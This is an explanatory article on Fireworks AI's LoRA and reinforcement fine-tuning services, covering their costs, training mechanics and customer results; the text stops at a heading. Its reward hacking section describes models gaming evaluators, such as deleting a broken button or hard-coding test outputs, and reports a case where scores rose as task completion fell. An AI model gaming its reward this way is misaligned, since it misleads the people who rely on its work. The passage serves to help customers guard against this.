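# Fireworks AI's fine-tuning services and its 2025 reinforcement fine-tuning platform

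## From running open models to customizing them with LoRA adapters

Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, runs open AI models for other businesses and sells them tools for adapting those models to their own work. Lin Qiao, its chief executive, founded it in 2022 with six colleagues from Meta, where Qiao had led the group that developed PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning. Bordeaux, in *Fireworks AI*, traces the business to the founders' observation that many companies could obtain a capable model but struggled to run it fast and affordably for large numbers of users. In July 2026 the company raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion, which Dina (2026), in *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*, described as a bet that companies will build their own AI and stop renting it from a big laboratory. Bordeaux relays the company's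 own count that it was then processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), 95 percent of them in models specialized on customers' data. The company decides what counts as specialized, but the figure suggests that customization has become a major part of its business.

Fireworks' first customization tools trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a model. In June 2025 the company added reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer writes a program to score the model's answers and training steers the model toward higher-scoring ones. Fireworks paused the managed version on 1 October 2026 and now directs customers to a Training API, where they write the training procedure themselves.

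A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables (matrices). Training sets these numbers. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another, a process called inference. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that others can download, run and modify them under a license. Running the model still takes GPUs (the processors that do the multiplying), and someone has to spread requests across them and keep the service up. Fireworks' original business was to provide the GPUs and do this work for customers.

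The simplest way to modify such a model is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The customer collects example prompts and the answers it wants. For each example, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the wanted answer, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. If x is the prompt and y₁ … y_T are the tokens of the answer, training minimizes −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training*, SFT usually needs hundreds of examples, or roughly 10 million tokens or more. The answers need to be verified, because the model learns mistakes as readily as correct answers.

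### How a LoRA adapter works

Supervised fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which is called full-parameter training. This takes a lot of memory, because the hardware must hold the weights, a correction for each weight and the training algorithm's running statistics. It also produces a second model as large as the first. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this.

Take one matrix W in the model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted model uses

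W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where the base model used W. The number r is the rank of the adapter. The constant α, which the person running the training picks in advance, sets how strongly the adapter acts, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly comparable from one rank to another. (Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* gives the formula without the scaling factor, simply as W plus BA.) B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Training then moves only A and B.

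If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8 percent of the number in W. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up a quarter of a megabyte and W takes up 34 megabytes. An adapter for a whole model has an A and B pair for each matrix it targets, but the proportion stays small. According to Fireworks AI's *Changelog*, the valid ranks in November 2025 ran from 4 to 32, so an adapter for this matrix would have between 0.2 and 1.6 percent as many weights as W.

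An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular base model and is useless without it. Fireworks AI warns that its copy of a base model may differ from the public one, so a customer who wants to use an adapter elsewhere should take that copy too.

This saving limits what the adapter can learn. The matrix A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can act along at most 16 independent directions, whatever the training data. A change of tone, a fixed output format or a company's own set of categories plausibly fits within that limit. A large body of new material, such as a language the base model barely knows, may well not. AWS's *Training types*, Amazon's guidance for its own training service, similarly recommends LoRA for lower cost and greater speed, and full fine-tuning for "large domain shifts". It gives no measurements to support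 this advice, so a customer who needs to know how much quality LoRA loses on a given task would have to train both ways and compare.

For a long time, Fireworks sold only LoRA fine-tuning, which is cheaper than full-parameter training. Its managed training service was still limited to LoRA in mid-2026, according to Fireworks AI's *Training Overview*. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* announced a separate preview of full-parameter training in April 2026, for models from Qwen3 8B (8 billion weights) up to Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion).

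### Serving many adapters on one model

LoRA saves money in training, but it may save more once the model is in use. Each time a model produces a token, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory. This takes about as long for one request as for several dozen, so operators group requests into batches that share each read. A customized model that runs on its own GPU and gets a request every few seconds can never fill a batch, so its owner pays for a GPU that is almost idle.

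Adapters offer a way out because the base weights are the same for everyone. For a request x that calls for adapter i, the computation splits into two terms:

y = Wx + (α/r) · Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

The GPU computes Wx, which is nearly all of the work, for every request in the batch at once, whichever adapters they need. It then computes the small term on the right separately for each adapter and adds it to the result. Fireworks AI calls its version cross-model continuous batching and adjusts the batch size as traffic changes. It loads adapters on demand and keeps recently used ones in a cache, so GPU memory does not limit how many a customer can have. However, Fireworks AI allows only up to 100 adapters on one deployment (one or more servers that host a single base model), according to its *Cost structure* as of July 2026.

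Fireworks AI reports that the first token often arrives 10 to 30 percent later with a LoRA adapter than from the base model, and that maximum throughput falls under heavy load. This is a larger slowdown than the count of weights suggests, since the extra term should add less than 1 percent to the work. The likely reason is that GPUs handle many tiny multiplications much less efficiently than one big one. The number of simultaneous requests matters more than the number of adapters registered on the deployment, which has little effect.

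A customer with a single adapter can avoid this slowdown with what Fireworks calls live merge. When the deployment starts, the system computes the merged weights W′ once and stores them in place of the base weights W. Requests then run at the speed of the base model, but that copy of the model cannot serve any other adapter.

| | Live merge | Multi-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters per deployment | One | Up to 100 |
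| Speed | Same as the base model | First token often 10–30% later; lower maximum throughput |
| Number format | 16-bit, or compressed after the merge | 16-bit only |
| Cost | A deployment for each adapter | One deployment for all adapters |
| Typical use | One model in production | Experiments, or many variants of one model |

Operators often quantize a model, compressing its weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that they take less memory and less time to read. Fireworks AI does not support multi-LoRA on quantized deployments, although many of its base models run quantized by default. A customer who wants many adapters therefore has to run the base model in a format that takes two to four times the memory. A merged model may also run slower than its base model. Base deployments often use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them.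 A tuned model may need its own draft model to keep up, which Fireworks offers to enterprise customers.

Fireworks AI also documents that if a customer requests a multi-LoRA configuration the company has not validated for that exact version of the base model, the system drops the configuration without an error message and falls back to a default. The deployment may then answer as the plain base model while the customer believes the adapter is in use. Testing for this would be worthwhile for a business that relies on its adapter to control the model's behavior.

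### The claim of 100-fold cost efficiency

Fireworks AI advertises multi-LoRA as 100 times more cost-efficient. The comparison is a specific one: 100 fine-tuned models on one shared base, against 100 fine-tuned models on other platforms that lack the technique and charge by the GPU. (The same announcement has another factor of 100, for a customer that had been using OpenAI's GPT-4. That is a comparison between different models and has nothing to do with this one.)

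In May 2024 Fireworks AI charged $3.89 an hour for one A100, a common data-center GPU. Running a hundred models on a hundred A100s would have cost $389 an hour, while running a hundred adapters on one would have cost $3.89. The hundredfold figure is correct, but it reflects the number of models and doesn't measure efficiency. With 20 models, the ratio would be 20. The figure also holds only while one GPU can carry the traffic of all hundred models.

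How long does it hold? Suppose each adapter's traffic would take up a fraction u of one GPU. Fireworks says that multi-LoRA speed and throughput approach 90 percent of the base model's, so N adapters need about N·u/0.9 GPUs, rounded up, where separate hosting needs N. For 100 adapters with steady traffic:

| Traffic per adapter, as a share of one GPU | GPUs if separate | GPUs if shared | Saving |
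|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 100-fold |
| 5% | 100 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 50% | 100 | 56 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 100 | 112 | none; sharing costs 12% more |

The full saving thus requires each adapter to use, on average, no more than about 0.9 percent of a GPU's capacity. Some businesses meet this condition, such as a software company with a separate adapter for each of its many small clients. But a company with three busy models would save at most a factor of three and might do better with live merge.

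Other assumptions also inflate the factor of 100. The comparison assumes the hundred separate GPUs run around the clock, but a customer can often shut down an idle deployment and accept a delay when the next request comes. If each model had work for only a tenth of the day, separate hosting would cost a tenth as much, and the advantage would shrink to about tenfold. Because of the 16-bit requirement, the saving also halves where a rival can host the compressed model on half as many GPUs. The factor of 100 disappears against a rival that also serves many adapters on one base model. Still, multi-LoRA is probably the only affordable way to host many lightly used variants, and the true saving will often be tenfold or more.

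### The services and their terms, 2023 to 2026

The platform supported this kind of sharing from the start. In its launch announcement, which is undated but dates from when Meta's LLaMA 2 (July 2023) was new, Fireworks AI described batching requests across adapters and promised to serve a tuned model at the price of its base "regardless of how much traffic it receives". At that stage, customers did the training themselves with recipes from the company and uploaded the result. A hosted training service followed, which was initially free and, according to Fireworks AI's *Fine-tuning models*, in a "pre-alpha phase".

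The paid version must date from between December 2023 and May 2024. Plushcap's *Fireworks launches fine-tuning service*, an outside summary of the company's announcement, names Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, among the supported models. By May 2024 Fireworks AI listed training prices per million tokens: $0.50 for models of up to 16 billion weights, $2 for Mixtral and $3 for models of up to 80 billion. Training was already cheap, at $5 for one pass over 10 million tokens of examples on a small model and $30 on a large one, and the main cost was serving.

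The multi-LoRA announcement dates from July 2024 or later, since it lists a price for Llama 3.1, which Meta released that month. Fireworks was naming a capability that was by then about a year old.

Supervised Fine-Tuning V2, a complete rewrite, followed on 13 June 2025, according to Plushcap. In his September 2025 slides, *AI Cloud for Agent Development*, Qiao (2025) listed its gains as training at twice the speed, support for large models such as DeepSeek R1 and V3, and examples of up to 131,000 tokens. It also introduced quantization-aware training. Compression rounds a model's weights, and a model tuned at full precision can lose some of what it learned when it is compressed. Quantization-aware training imitates the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. According to Fireworks AI, the service then added support for models that read images (29 July), OpenAI's open-weight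 gpt-oss models (10 August) and training examples that include a model's written-out reasoning (22 August).

As Fireworks AI's training services grew, serving a lightly used adapter became more expensive. In May 2024 the company hosted adapters on shared "serverless" machines and charged the same per-token rate as for the base model, which was $0.20 per million tokens for smaller models. A customer with one adapter and a million tokens of traffic a day paid 20 cents a day. By July 2026 Fireworks AI required a dedicated deployment for any adapter and billed it by the GPU-second. At the 2024 rate for an A100, running a deployment all day costs $93, more than 460 times as much for the same traffic.

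The multi-LoRA announcement partly reflects the change. In Plushcap's summary, the $0.20 price applies to the serverless service. The text now on the website keeps that price but directs customers to deployments they rent by the GPU, where per-token pricing does not apply. Fireworks used to pool all its customers' adapters on one base model, so even a customer with a single adapter shared in the saving. Now each customer pools only its own adapters, so the 100-fold figure still holds for a company with a hundred rarely used adapters, but a company with one saves nothing from pooling.

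In late 2026, Fireworks AI was again serving adapters on shared machines and billing by the token, but only for selected base models and as a preview that customers had to request.

When Fireworks AI paused managed reinforcement fine-tuning on 1 October 2026, it told customers that supervised fine-tuning was unaffected, but by the end of November it had closed that service to new jobs as well. Customers can still deploy the models they trained there, but they must use the Training API for further training, paying per token on shared hardware or by the hour for reserved GPUs.

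## Training a model against the customer's own reward function

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write correct answers, but for many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than writing one. Checking whether a program compiles takes seconds, while fixing one that doesn't may take a programmer an hour. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) takes advantage of this by scoring the model's own answers and training on those scores.

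Fireworks announced its RFT service as a beta at a developer conference on 28 May 2025 (Fireworks AI, 2025). The company dates the release to 13 June in its changelog, and Qiao still called the service a beta in September. According to the launch announcement, *Reinforcement Fine Tuning (Beta)*, customers could train Meta's Llama models, Microsoft's Phi 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 3, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, free for the first two weeks. The customer supplied prompts and an evaluator, Fireworks' term for a Python function that scores an answer. Fireworks provided the GPUs, generated the answers, ran the evaluator on them and updated the adapter.

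### Evaluators

The simplest evaluator compares the model's answer with a known correct one. Fireworks used this method for a customer service agent that had to write function calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to look up an order. Checking for an exact match takes little compute and requires no judgment, but it misses errors in anything it doesn't compare. In an early Fireworks experiment, the evaluator checked only whether the model had picked the right function, so a call with the right function name and the wrong order number would have received a full score.

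When a task has no single correct answer, the evaluator can run the output, for example by compiling a program the model has written or putting it through a set of tests. For work that no rule can grade, such as fiction, the evaluator can use a second model as a judge. In Fireworks' creative writing example, the model wrote two versions of each piece and the judge picked the better one. This adds the cost of running the judge to every comparison, and the model also learns the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

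Fireworks released a Python library called reward-kit for writing evaluators. The customer marks a function as a reward function, tries it on sample conversations and uploads it. The company's tutorials use very simple examples. The evaluator in Fireworks AI's *Getting Started with Reward Functions* divides the number of words in the answer by 100 and caps the result at 1. The one in *Developing Evaluators* returns 1 if the first message of the conversation contains the word "fireworks" and 0 if it doesn't. In the tutorial that is the only message, but in a training run it would normally be part of the prompt, so every answer to that prompt would get the same score.

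A library called Eval Protocol replaced reward-kit during 2025. The latest version of reward-kit on a package mirror, Fireworks AI's *reward-kit 0.4.1* (2025), dates from 13 July. An early release of the new library, described in PyPI's *Eval Protocol*, has almost the same summary and commands, so it is probably the same code under a new name. Its purpose became broader, however. Fireworks AI's *Announcing Eval Protocol* describes evaluations as a kind of unit test, the small automatic checks that programmers run whenever they change their code. A customer could use one evaluator to compare two models, then to block a faulty release, and later to provide the reward in training.

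Fireworks AI's *Eval Protocol* extended the library to agents, which take many steps and use tools. The customer leaves the agent running where it is, the library records each model call and tool result, and the evaluator scores the complete record. The same evaluator works with other training systems, including OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning and the open-source library TRL, which gave customers some protection when Fireworks later withdrew its own service.

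### One training step

Fireworks did not name its training algorithm at launch. According to Fireworks AI's *Parameter Tuning*, which documents the managed service as it stood before the pause, the default was GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, and Fireworks AI confirms this in its guide to managed jobs. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning. One step goes as follows:

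1. The model generates a group of G answers to one prompt. The default was eight, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens to make them differ.
2. The evaluator scores them, which gives rewards r₁ … r_G.
3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It adjusts the adapter so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

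Suppose the model writes four answers and the evaluator gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (The sample code that Fireworks AI publishes uses a slightly different standard deviation, dividing by G − 1 where the usual formula divides by G, and would give ±0.87. The direction of the update is the same.)

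An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict an answer's score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO compares the actual score with the group's mean score instead, which saves the memory and training that the second model would need.

For the update itself, let ρ be the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. Training maximizes the average over all tokens of

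min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A) − 0.001 · KL

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability again in that step does not increase the objective further. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the small penalty on it discourages drift. Every token in an answer gets the same A, so a correct answer also reinforces any mistaken or useless steps that led to it.

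For larger datasets, the managed service by default generated 1,600 answers to 200 prompts before each round of training. Two passes over 1,000 prompts therefore took ten rounds and 16,000 scored answers.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. It makes no difference whether they are all right or all wrong. The managed service dropped such groups and did not replace them. This means RFT can only improve a model on tasks where it already succeeds some of the time. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

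| Success rate on the prompt | Chance that a group of eight is useful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

In another early Fireworks experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to multiply four-digit numbers by two-digit ones. Its accuracy rose from about 25 percent before training to about 70 percent after. If it had almost never answered correctly, training would have discarded most of its groups. The usual remedy is to teach the model the basics with supervised fine-tuning first, and from January 2026 Fireworks AI let customers start an RFT job from a model they had tuned that way. The company also recommended evaluators that return a range of scores, so that a partly correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

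### Reward hacking

Training raises the score, which is only a stand-in for what the customer wants. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task.

A customer might train a model to repair broken web applications, using an evaluator that returns 1 if the repaired code compiles. One application has an export button that calls a function that doesn't exist. The proper repair is to write the function, though the model can also delete the button. Both versions compile and score 1, but deleting the faulty code is far easier and works for almost any error.

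GRPO can then strongly reinforce the deletion. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, seven attempt the task but fail to compile, and one deletes the button. The deletion gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failed attempt gets −0.38. After enough such groups, the model makes deletions like this routinely. The customer sees a rising reward curve, as it would if the model were learning to write better code.

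Fireworks knew of the problem from the start. In the launch announcement, Fireworks AI wrote of evaluators that test whether code compiles that "laziness and reward hacking present challenges", and that the evaluator has to account for both. A repaired evaluator for the example might look like this:

```python
def evaluate(original, fixed, tests):
    if not compiles(fixed):
        return 0.0
    if removed_features(original, fixed):   # buttons, pages, functions
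        return 0.0
    return fraction_passed(tests, fixed)
```

Deleting the button now scores 0. But the model could keep the button and make it do nothing, which passes unless one of the tests clicks it. It could also catch the error and hide it from the user, or write code that returns exactly the values the tests expect. The evaluator also wrongly rejects a good repair that removes a function the application no longer needs. More tests would close some of these gaps, though probably never all.

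Under GRPO, a small partial reward can affect training as much as a full one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Suppose a customer gives 0.2 to any repair that compiles and keeps the rest of the score for passing the tests. Rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, namely +1.73 for the first repair and −0.58 for each of the others. If no repair passes the tests on a hard prompt and only one compiles, training reinforces that repair as strongly as if it alone had passed.

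Fireworks AI wrote that stronger judge models had made crude tricks rare, such as repeating one token to fool the judge. It said the more common problem was "doing-the-minimum", where a model learns the edges of the scoring rules, and advised customers to treat evaluators like production code. The company gave no measurements to support this. It sees many training runs but also sells them, so its claim that crude tricks are rare deserves some caution.

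Simple rules are easy to game. One sample evaluator from PyPI bases 30 percent of the score on length and 70 percent on phrases like "for example" and "such as". Any 100 words that include two of the phrases get a perfect score. The sample shows how to combine two measures and is unsuitable for training, but a customer in a hurry could easily write something similar.

According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Agent*, customers did not have to write the evaluator themselves, because the company's AI agent could produce one from their dataset alone. This saves work, but unless someone reads the generated evaluator, the model trains toward criteria that nobody at the customer has chosen. The best safeguard is probably to read a sample of the answers during training and to test the finished model with a different evaluator. Fireworks made this easier in December 2025 by letting customers download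 the logs of their training runs.

### From managed RFT to the Training API

On 1 October 2026 Fireworks AI stopped accepting new managed RFT jobs. The service had been limited to LoRA adapters and a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of 32,000 tokens. Customers could no longer use Fireworks to fine-tune the 70 models that had been tunable only through managed RFT, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, the largest models in the original beta. Fireworks gave no reason for the pause. A theft of secrets from evaluation jobs was discovered five days later, but there is no known link between the two.

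The pause became permanent. By late November, Fireworks AI had removed the service, its evaluators and its evaluation jobs, and had marked unfinished training jobs as failed. Customers can still deploy the models they trained.

Managed supervised fine-tuning and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no evaluator) followed within weeks. On 2 November, Fireworks' changelog still listed managed training as available for one DeepSeek model. Later that month, Fireworks AI closed both services to new jobs but let queued and running jobs finish.

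The replacement is the Training API, which moved from a preview in April 2026 to general availability later that year. The customer writes the training loop as a Python program and runs it on its own machine. The program requests answers from a copy of the model on Fireworks' GPUs, scores them, and passes them to a trainer, also on Fireworks' GPUs, which updates the weights. Fireworks then loads the new weights into the copy that produces the answers, without restarting it. The API comes in two versions:

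| | Managed RFT | Serverless Training | Dedicated Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the loop | Fireworks | Customer | Customer |
| What it trains | LoRA adapter | LoRA adapter | LoRA adapter or all weights |
| Longest context | 32,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens on several models | Up to 524,000 tokens |
| GPUs | Run by Fireworks | Shared | Reserved for the customer |
| Access in late 2026 | Removed | Open | On request |

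Generating answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, and the answers vary greatly in length. If the trainer waits for a whole batch, one very long answer can leave many GPUs idle. Fireworks AI therefore supports asynchronous training, in which the model starts on the next batch of answers while the trainer is still processing the last one. Some answers then come from slightly outdated weights. The ratio ρ helps correct for this by measuring how much the model has changed since it generated the answer. Customers can also limit how outdated these weights may be.

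The correction only works if the trainer and the engine that generates answers compute the same probabilities. They are different programs, and even with identical weights their results can differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The ratio ρ then differs from 1 although the model hasn't changed, and training responds to a change that never happened. An error of 0.1 percent per token can compound to a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens if the errors all go in the same direction.

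The danger is greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change the result considerably. Fireworks records which subnetworks the model used when it wrote an answer and makes the trainer use the same ones. It also matches the number formats and the order of operations between generation and training. Fireworks publishes the remaining gap for each model, measured as a KL divergence, and considers anything below 0.01 good enough for production.

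The change lets customers with machine learning staff train all of a model's weights with reinforcement learning, work with much longer documents and use their own training objectives. Their reward code also runs in their own program, so they no longer have to upload it.

In exchange, they now do much of the work that managed RFT did for them. At launch, Fireworks promised that customers would only have to write a scoring function. With Fireworks AI's *Cookbook*, a collection of ready-made training programs, they must also write the code that produces each answer and returns its tokens, their probabilities and a marker for the ones to train on. The program for asynchronous GRPO handles the scheduling and the updates. But the company labelled it experimental and warned that changes to its settings might break programs written for earlier versions, which makes it an awkward replacement for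 a service that businesses were using in production.

Customers are now responsible for finding mistakes in the training loop. Fireworks AI's sample GRPO code pools the rewards of all the prompts in a batch before subtracting the mean. This is correct with the default of one prompt per batch. If a customer raises that number without changing the calculation, a rare success on a hard prompt counts for no more than a routine success on an easy one. The program would still run, but it would train a worse model.

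When the software can't parse an agent's output, the Cookbook's program discards the whole attempt, including the steps that went well. This keeps corrupted data out of training, but it also means that training doesn't penalize badly formed output. Fireworks AI advises customers to monitor the number of discarded attempts.

For customers without such expertise, Fireworks AI suggests using a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which can plan the job and show its cost before starting it. The company also offers Fireworks Lab, where its own researchers and engineers build the model with the customer's team. The coding agent will probably suit a routine job, but the customer still has to decide what a good answer is. A small company with an unusual task may find the new arrangement harder to use than the one it replaced.

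## What the reported results show

The value of fine-tuning a model depends on how the result compares with the same model without the fine-tuning, the same model with better software around it, or a stronger model rented from a big laboratory. Most of the published figures come from Fireworks or its customers, and each covers a narrow task. The announcements describe only successes. At an event held by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Fireworks, Qiao acknowledged that teams can "burn money and time and not reach their ideal results", according to the transcript in the firm's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*.

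### Vercel's code fixer

Vercel's v0 builds websites from written requests. A large model writes the code and a smaller one, vercel-autofixer-01, corrects its errors. Vercel and Fireworks trained the fixer with RFT, starting from an open model they did not name. Vercel's *Introducing the v0 composite model family* compares it with models Vercel could have used instead:

| Model | Error-free outputs | Characters per second | Fixer's speed advantage |
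|---|---|---|---|
| vercel-autofixer-01 | 86.14% | 8,130 | |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 89.55% | 559 | 15-fold |
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.33% | 239 | 34-fold |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 70.3% | 627 | 13-fold |

The fixer's score works out to 87 out of 101, so the test probably had about a hundred cases. With so few cases, a three-point gap could easily be chance, so Vercel's description of the first three models as "at par" is fair. The last row is the most informative because it shows Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in early versions of v0's fixer. The new fixer's outputs had errors about half as often as that model's. But Vercel gives no score for the new fixer's base model before training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RFT.

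Some of the speed comes from speculative decoding. Bordeaux reports that the fixer uses this technique with guesses based on short sequences of earlier tokens instead of a draft model. A code fixer mostly copies its input, so these guesses are probably right most of the time. According to Red Hat Developer's *How speculative decoding delivers faster LLM inference* (2026), a correct guess yields three to five tokens in the time it takes to generate one, without changing the final output. Vercel could have had this speedup with an open model it hadn't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning probably made a fast model accurate enough to use. It may also have saved repeat attempts, since a Vercel engineer said the previous model needed two passes to repair a file and the new one needed one.

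Fireworks AI also credits the project with a 93 percent error-free rate for v0. That figure is for the whole system, in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code using documentation that Vercel retrieves. Vercel measured 64.71 percent for Sonnet 4 alone and 93.87 percent for the system. The fixer accounts for some of the 29-point difference, but Vercel doesn't say how much. Vercel kept a closed model for writing the code because, in 2025, it found open models far behind on that task.

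### The two 32-billion-parameter models

The 2025 launch announcement described two other models, both with 32 billion parameters. One was the customer service agent that wrote function calls. Fireworks AI says the agent outperformed GPT-4o on the customer's own tests, but doesn't name the customer or give a score. The training combined supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

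The other was the creative writing model, which won 75 percent of comparisons with its base model. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50 percent. Both models started from the same weights, so the gain must come from training. Large models judged both the training and the final test. Fireworks used new prompts for the test, which guards against memorized answers. But the model could still have won by learning what judges of this kind like, so only human readers could settle whether the writing improved.

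### Genspark's research agent and slide model

In 2025 Genspark, which sells AI agents for office work, used reinforcement fine-tuning to train a research agent from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model. Fireworks AI's *Kimi on Fireworks* reports 12 percent better quality than closed models, 33 percent more tool calls and half the cost. Plushcap's *Genspark's Deep Research Agent Outperforms a Frontier Closed Model in Quality*, a summary of Fireworks' case study, gives the same figures, but Plushcap's summary of a later Fireworks announcement puts the quality gain at 10 percent. More tool calls, such as web searches, may mean more thorough research or just more activity. The lower cost may come more from the price of running an open model than from the training.

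A second project, from 2026, has better evidence. Fireworks AI's *Gen-1 Slides* describes a model that plans, writes and checks slide decks. Fireworks and Genspark trained it from the open-weight MiniMax M3, first on curated decks and then with reinforcement learning. On 200 real tasks, Genspark's own graders rated the model level with Claude Opus 5 or slightly ahead. A thousand decks cost about $400, compared with $4,200 using Opus 5.

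In live use, the share of decks with low ratings fell from 18 percent with the base model to 3.6 percent with the trained model. This is probably the best evidence for training in any of Fireworks' cases, because it compares the model with its own base in the actual product. Fireworks doesn't say how many decks it counted or whether the two models received comparable requests.

The result took more than 100 experiments. In one, the total score rose because the slides looked better, even though the model was completing less of the task. Researchers noticed this only by reading the model's work.

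### Harvey Tenet

Harvey, a legal software company, announced Tenet in August 2026 and described its training in unusual detail in the *Tenet Research Preview*. Harvey and Fireworks trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal matters. Each matter had a set of documents, a short request from a simulated partner and an average of 50 pass/fail criteria. They used Kimi K2.6 to grade the work and trained the adapter with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. Training used about 150 GPUs over two months.

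The main test was Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe it in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* as an open-source test of complex legal work. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. According to Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, Tenet passed 19.7 percent of tasks at $5.92 per task, and untrained K3 passed 10.8 percent at $5.62 per task. That is about $30 per passed task for Tenet and $52 for K3, excluding the cost of training.

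Requiring a model to meet every criterion magnifies small improvements. If a task had 50 criteria and a model met each one independently, raising its success rate per criterion from 95.7 to 96.8 percent would raise its pass rate from 10.8 to 19.7 percent. This is only a rough guide, because real failures cluster. The near-doubling may still matter to a law firm, since one missed clause can spoil a memo.

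The two scores also come from different testers. Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an added tool that lets the model declare its work finished, and took K3's score from Vals, an outside evaluator. Small differences in setup can change LAB results substantially. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports 14.9 percent for untrained K3. Kimi (2026), the website of K3's developer, cites 26.7 percent from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) says the firm's version uses 120 private tasks, its own judge and its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and files and runs it step by step). The spread between testers is wider than the gain Harvey attributes to training. A firm estimate of that gain would require running both models in the same harness with the same judge.

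Comparing Tenet with Claude Fable 5 would help a law firm choose between products, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fable 5 scored 14.4 percent in Mercor's test and 14.2 percent in Artificial Analysis's, below the K3 base model both times. Much of any lead Tenet has over Fable 5 may therefore come from K3.

Results on other benchmarks help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the harness. On APEX Agents, a set of corporate law tasks from Mercor, Fireworks reports that K3 scored 58.8 percent and Tenet 74.0 percent. But Harvey found that K3 without fine-tuning scored 67.5 percent in Harvey's harness. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 of the 15.2 points and fine-tuning for 6.5. On Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test that Harvey ran in its standard harness, Tenet gained 6.2 points. Neither benchmark appeared in training, so a gain of about six points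 on unfamiliar legal work seems plausible.

On LAB's contract tasks, the rise from 9.3 to 11.3 percent is too small to mean much, because the test has only 50 tasks and two percentage points equals one task.

Training against a list of criteria has a further weakness, because a memo can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* added a check for this and gave no credit for work with a serious fabrication. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0 percent of the criteria, the most of any leading model, but averaged 1.68 serious fabrications per task and scored 8.9 percent. Harvey helped design the check after finding in its studies that such errors strongly affect which work lawyers prefer.

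### Factory's secret detector

Factory makes coding agents called Droids. *Droid Shield 2.0* (Sima, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for passwords and access keys in code before a Droid publishes it. Factory added two models, each a LoRA adapter on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B. One looks for secrets the scanner missed, and the other clears false alarms. Fireworks AI reports that, with false alarms limited to 5 percent, the trained model caught about 70 percent of real secrets and GPT-5.5 caught about 59 percent.

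The budget presumably means that each model may flag at most 5 percent of harmless lines. This makes the comparison fair, because any detector can catch more secrets by raising more alarms. If one line in a hundred held a secret, 1,000 lines would still produce about 50 false alarms and seven correct ones.

Factory's *Open Secure AI Alliance* states that both models were trained on CredData, a public collection from Samsung, and Plushcap's *Droid Shield 2.0* reports that Factory also tested them mainly on CredData. They had therefore learned the collection's labeling conventions, while GPT-5.5 presumably had not. The lead over GPT-5.5 might shrink on a company's own code. Factory has published the adapters, so outsiders can check.

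### Cursor's Composer

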